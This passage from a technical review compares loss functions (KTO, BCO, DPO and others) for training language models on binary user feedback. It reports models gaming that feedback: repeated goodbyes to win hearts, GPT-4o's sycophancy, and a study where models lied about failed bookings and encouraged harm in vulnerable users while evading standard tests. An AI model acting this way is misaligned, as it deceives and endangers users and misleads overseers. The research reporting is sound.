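That approach works only if a model trained on unrelated single responses can rank several responses to the same prompt. To test this, the team took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one random response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

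This is good evidence that the unpaired format does little harm by itself, but much weaker evidence about user labels. Each label came from a comparison, so the boundary always lay between two responses to the same prompt, and nobody chose which responses to rate. The test therefore left out differences in how harshly users rate, self-selection in what they rate, and responses they leave unrated.

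The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, varying the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
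| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is statistically clear, but it amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Predicted hearts were also useful for forecasting, since the average predicted score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts.

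The side effects follow from when and why users give hearts. Users often give one as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both models trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

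### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

According to OpenAI's later account, the update combined the reward based on thumbs ratings with several other changes, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

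The tests before release failed partly because they, like the training, relied on user feedback. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and such trials included thumbs ratings among their measures. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model scores well both in training and in the test. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

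OpenAI describes the training as reinforcement learning with several reward signals but doesn't name the loss. The episode is therefore evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and how a developer weights it, but it can't support a conclusion about KTO or BCO.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did use KTO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeatedly on feedback from simulated users. In each round:

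1. The model talked to simulated users, usually played by another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
2. The simulated users rated its responses from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations became desirable examples and the bottom sixteenth became undesirable ones. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. The model trained on these examples with KTO for one epoch, with β = 0.1.

The researchers designed the users so that harmful behaviour could earn high ratings. When a booking tool failed, for instance, users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In simulated therapy sessions, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted approval. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although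 the original model had rarely shown most of them.

Later experiments made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and to behave badly only with them. In another version, half of the users were vulnerable and the only clue was their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red. These changes barely affected scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

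Attempts to prevent this had limited success. The behaviour persisted even when up to three quarters of the training data came from safety datasets. Filtering out harmful conversations with GPT-4o mini often helped, but in the booking task the model became better at steering users away from booking, even though it stopped lying.

The experiments show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but they do not measure how often real users give it. The booking tool always failed, and the users' reactions came from prompts the researchers wrote.

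### Faults of the label and faults of the loss

Changing the loss while keeping the labels can help locate the source of a failure. In early trials, Williams and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations and got similar results, though training was slower and less reliable. They therefore attribute the manipulation to the feedback, and expect stronger training methods to make it more effective. Unstable boundaries can't explain the manipulation either, because the simulated users applied their standards consistently enough for the model to learn them, and the middling conversations had been removed.

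The opposite test keeps the loss and corrects the labels. If every label were correct and KTO still weighted right answers to hard and easy prompts equally at the start of training, the problem would be KTO's reference point. A per-prompt baseline could fix that, but it couldn't fix a feedback log in which users reward false reassurance, because the reassuring answer would still score above the baseline.

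The loss affects how far a policy follows a bad label, since cross-entropy stops at the approval rate while KTO keeps pushing towards certainty. But neither loss protects against a mistake that most raters make. Differences in how strictly raters judge should be addressed during data collection, for example by asking each rater to judge several responses or to compare them.

### A coding assistant with a chosen boundary

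A developer can also set the boundary openly instead of inheriting it from users. The code editor Cursor suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept one by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains its model on these choices. Suppose that the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. The reward can then be 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is

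0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. In general, a reward of a for acceptance and −b for rejection puts the boundary at b/(a + b). This is the same formula as for class weights, with a as the weight on desirable examples and b as the weight on undesirable ones.

The boundary has a clear meaning here because the model can make no suggestion, which earns a fixed reward of zero. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25, which is 1 and 0 with 0.25 subtracted from each. If the model always had to make a suggestion, this subtraction would not change the average update, because the training data comes from the current policy. A chatbot usually has to answer, so it has no equivalent option.

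The 25% is an illustration, and Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible later suggestions. The company collects new user data for each update, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (C# Corner, September 2025) reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same amount of typing, so the entire reduction was in rejected ones.

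Acceptance data also avoids some of the self-selection in thumbs data, because every suggestion shown gets a label. But the developer still has to decide what counts as a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a similar model, the software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 11 seconds checking a long suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it.

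## Head-to-head tests of binary, scalar and pairwise losses

A developer may want to know which loss gives the best model from a fixed dataset, a fixed annotation budget, or the votes users happen to leave. Almost all published experiments use a fixed dataset. Researchers typically take a set of comparisons, train DPO on the whole comparisons, and split each one into a desirable winner and an undesirable loser for KTO or BCO. This holds the data constant, but it trains the binary losses on labels that no user gave. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, makes a related criticism of the whole field, that it is often unclear how the structure of feedback, the training method and the evaluation relate to each other.

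### Early results from the methods' own developers

The developers of KTO, BCO, DRO and NCA ran all the tests in this table, and each group included its own method.

| Run by the developers of | Models | Training data | Judge or test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Pythia 1.4B to 12B, Llama 7B to 30B | Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP | GPT-4 | KTO and DPO about equal after supervised fine-tuning |
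| KTO | Zephyr-SFT 7B | UltraFeedback | GSM8K | KTO 53.5%, DPO 40.0% |
| KTO | Mistral-7B | OpenAssistant | GPT-4 | KTO with one response per prompt 63.1%, DPO 60.0% |
| BCO | Llama 3B and 8B, Qwen 3B and 7B | UltraFeedback, Capybara | GPT-4o | BCO about equal to DPO, KTO usually below both |
| BCO | The same four | HelpSteer2 | GPT-4o | BCO above DPO on all four, KTO above DPO only on small models |
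| DRO | T5 770M | UltraFeedback | PaLM 2 | DRO preferred to KTO 63.4% of the time |
| DRO | T5 3B | UltraFeedback | PaLM 2 | DRO preferred to KTO 57.5% of the time |
| NCA | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | MT-bench | KTO 7.12, DPO 7.34, NCA 7.52, InfoNCA 7.63 |

Each group found that its own method matched or beat the main rivals. KTO, for example, equals or beats DPO in the KTO paper but usually trails it elsewhere. In a 2024 preprint, Jung and colleagues tested both methods on Anthropic-HH, a set of human comparisons of chatbot replies, and KTO gained only about half as much as DPO.

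The second half of the Pythia and Llama experiment, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, favours KTO more strongly. KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Without supervised fine-tuning, the DPO models rambled and invented entire conversations, and the judge's instructions called for concise answers. The result is a good reason to choose KTO when skipping supervised fine-tuning, but it matters less to developers who fine-tune first, as is usual.

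KTO's gain over DPO on Zephyr-SFT was also not large on every benchmark. It was less than a point on MMLU and on HumanEval, a programming test.

In the DRO experiments, DRO trained on the scores themselves, while KTO trained on binary labels derived from them. Richemond and colleagues labelled a response desirable if its score was above the average of its batch of 32. The smaller model saw each response about five times during training, so a middling response could be labelled desirable in one batch and undesirable in another. They tuned β for KTO but left DRO's at its default. KTO's best value, 5, was the highest of the three they tried, so a larger one might have worked better still. DRO's lead was smaller with the larger model. Against the fine-tuned starting model, DRO and KTO had win rates of 78.9% and 67.5% at 770 million parameters, and 81.5% and 78.2% at 3 billion.

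In the NCA paper, the ranking of the losses depends on the benchmark. KTO had the lowest MT-bench score of the preference-trained models, but on AlpacaEval it scored 91.9%, ahead of DPO (90.6%) and NCA (90.3%) and just behind InfoNCA (92.4%). These margins are small enough to be due to chance.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* has a much clearer result on reasoning, from models trained with NCA and DPO on the same pairs of solutions. DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on eight maths, coding and reasoning tests from 24.5% to 25.5%, while NCA raised it to 35.7%. DPO lowered a larger Mixtral model's average from 56.3% to 50.1%, while NCA raised it to 57.9%. NCA's separate term for each response seems to have helped even though the data consisted of ordinary pairs.

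### Why the results conflict

The learning rate may partly explain this result. KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, and Jung and colleagues used the same rate for both. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for every method, and KTO still did at least as well as DPO.

Before testing UNA, Wang and colleagues searched for good settings and chose the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the same β for DPO and KTO. The table averages their results on seven benchmarks after training on HelpSteer2. They used split pairs to train with KTO and the cross-entropy loss, and the scores to train with the squared-error loss.

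| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.9 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 47.2 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 56.0 |
| KTO | 47.0 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 56.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.0 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 55.3 |
| Squared error on scores | 50.4 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 61.4 |

DPO and KTO score within a point of each other on every model, and each scores higher on two of them. On Qwen, neither improved on the starting model. The squared-error loss leads by 1.7 to 5 points, perhaps helped by its higher learning rate. Most of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice, which is a poor test of how well a model writes.

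Papers that report results for "KTO" may not all use the same loss. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025), the formula for the KTO baseline uses log σ instead of σ, a change that seriously hurt performance in the KTO paper's ablations. It also reverses the sign of the reference point for undesirable responses. If the code matches the printed formula, the experiment tested a different loss, and a poor result wouldn't be evidence against KTO.

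Judges also differ between papers. The KTO paper's judge considered helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, while the DRO paper's considered helpfulness. In the BCO experiments, KTO usually had a lower win rate than DPO, and its responses tended to be shorter. A judge that favored long answers could explain this pattern, as could a KTO model that had learned too little.

### Independent comparisons

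Researchers with no method of their own to promote have since run broader tests. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how models that learn preferences in one domain perform in another. They used DPO, KTO and three other methods to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B that had no previous chat training. KTO's labels again came from splitting each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example.

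In their summarisation test, people's preferences were about summaries of Reddit posts, and the new domain was news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the Llama model's summary to a human-written one. In the last row, a larger model's summaries of the news articles counted as better than the originals.

| Data for fine-tuning, then for preferences | DPO on Reddit | KTO on Reddit | DPO on news | KTO on news |
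|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, then Reddit | 89.9 | 81.1 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| Reddit and news, then Reddit | 87.7 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| News, then Reddit | 67.8 | 65.1 | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| Synthetic news, then synthetic news | 95.8 | 95.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

DPO is well ahead on Reddit and news in the first two rows. On news, the methods are nearly level in the third row, and KTO leads in the fourth. The choice of data makes a larger difference than the choice between these losses. With the synthetic summaries, plain supervised fine-tuning scored 83.4% on news, so neither KTO nor DPO gained anything on news from also training on the summaries labelled as worse. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it.

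KTO did best on safety. The researchers trained the models on pairs of responses about cybercrime, then tested them on requests involving violence. Without prior supervised fine-tuning, 76.5% of the KTO-trained OLMo model's responses passed OpenAI's automatic moderation check, compared with 58.1% for DPO. Llama trained with KTO reached 70.5% without supervised fine-tuning, but only 35.5% when supervised fine-tuning on the cybercrime data came first, barely above the untrained model's 32.9%.

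Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO may have benefited from unpaired labels. That explanation doesn't fit their labels well, because the labels came from comparing paired responses. The safer response in each pair was labeled desirable, even if both were dangerous.

Win rates also don't show whether a model's summaries have become less varied, because the judge sees one summary at a time. The researchers had the Llama models write 16 summaries of each article and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they were all alike. Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data gave 0.46, and DPO gave 0.24. After training on the synthetic summaries, KTO, DPO and the other methods that learn from a fixed dataset fell to 0.07 or 0.08. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that train on the model's new responses, scored 0.22 and 0.25.

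Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether the ranking holds as models grow. Li implemented all the losses in one codebase and trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K problems. DPO, KTO and SimPO used pairs of the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used the correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
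|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

KTO scores about 2 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but almost 4 points lower at 7 billion. SimPO moves from last to first between the two sizes. A ranking at one size may therefore not hold at another, although the evidence for KTO's reversal is fairly weak. KTO's scores at 1.5 billion varied between runs by nearly as much as its lead over DPO, and its 7-billion result comes from a single run.

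Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, twice DPO's usual rate and a fifth of the rate KTO's developers recommend. The scores also partly measure formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of the problems when the marking accepted answers in any format, but only 10.7% under the strict marking used here.

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 alternatives, including KTO. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, but with so few runs and a strict correction for making 19 comparisons, a useful gain could fail to reach significance. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a pairwise term, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not significant.

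Li estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point, compared with about 9 for training on new responses instead of a fixed dataset. The 1-point estimate looks too low for the largest model, where SimPO beat KTO by 5.6 points. The differences between losses nearly disappeared outside the training task. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

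In the newer tests, either KTO or DPO can perform better, depending on the model's size, its earlier training and the task. Together, these tests don't support the early claim that KTO generally matches or exceeds DPO, or the opposite claim that it generally falls short.

### The same annotation budget

Even if binary and pairwise losses perform equally well on the same data, binary feedback could be the better choice if its labels cost less. At the prices that Bansal, Dang and Grover paid for GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgements, the same money buys about twice as many ratings as comparisons. None of the experiments above tested this directly, which would mean spending the same amount on ratings and comparisons, training KTO or BCO on the ratings and DPO on the comparisons, and comparing the models.

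In KTO's tests with one response per prompt, each label came from a comparison or ranking, so someone had already judged the discarded responses too. These tests show that KTO can learn from fewer responses, but they don't show that it needs less annotation.

The BCO paper's experiment on HelpSteer2 is more informative because BCO and DPO used the same ratings, so the annotation cost was identical. Jung and colleagues gave DPO the two responses to each prompt as a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. For BCO and KTO, they counted the top helpfulness score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. BCO had a higher win rate than DPO on all four models.

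The conversion keeps information that DPO does not use. If two responses score 2 and 1, DPO trains the model to prefer the 2, while BCO treats both as undesirable. If both score 4, DPO cannot use the pair, but BCO could train on both as desirable responses. Jung and colleagues removed tied pairs from BCO's data too, to keep the prompts the same, so BCO won without the extra data from ties.

KTO was trained on the same labels as BCO but beat DPO only on the small models, so the binary format alone can't explain BCO's success. The low learning rate may have hurt KTO's results here as well. DPO was trained on pairs built from ratings, which often disagree with the choices people make when they compare two responses directly, so it might have done better with pairs from direct comparisons.

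For a developer who already has ratings, this is the best evidence for a binary loss. But it comes from BCO's own developers, and Wang and colleagues' results on the same dataset are less encouraging. Their cross-entropy loss beat DPO on two models and lost to it on two others. Their loss lacked BCO's reward shift and treated the better response in each pair as desirable, whatever its score.

### Feedback that users leave on their own

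HelpSteer2 is also the closest of these datasets to real use, because most of its prompts come from conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. But its scores come from annotators, who rated every response they were given, whereas a chatbot's users choose what to rate.

None of the experiments above trained on such votes, so they can't show which loss handles them best. A dataset of split comparisons mostly lacks the problems that set user feedback apart, such as classes of very different sizes and complaints concentrated on certain topics. KTO and uncorrected BCO did poorly in some tests that simulate a mismatch between prompts, which suggests that the ranking of the losses could change on user feedback.

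DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, so it can't use a log with only one response per prompt. For such a log, the main alternative to KTO or BCO is to train a reward model on the votes and use it to score several new responses to each prompt, as Meta did with heart reactions. A useful experiment would train one model this way and another with KTO or BCO, both on the same log, and then assign new users to the two models at random. It should also measure more than those users' votes, because a model could win more votes by flattering people.

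### Losses in released models

Published accounts of training only partly show which losses developers use. Apertus, which switched from QRPO to DPO, is one documented case. An older example is Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, whose technical report Wang and colleagues cite for RPO, a loss that fits the model's predicted rewards to labelled ones, much as UNA does.

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have all trained models on their users' reactions, but none reports using KTO or BCO. They instead describe training on responses the model has just written, or on fresh user data collected for each update. This fits Li's finding that new responses can matter more than the choice of loss, though the companies haven't published comparisons that would show whether that was their reason.
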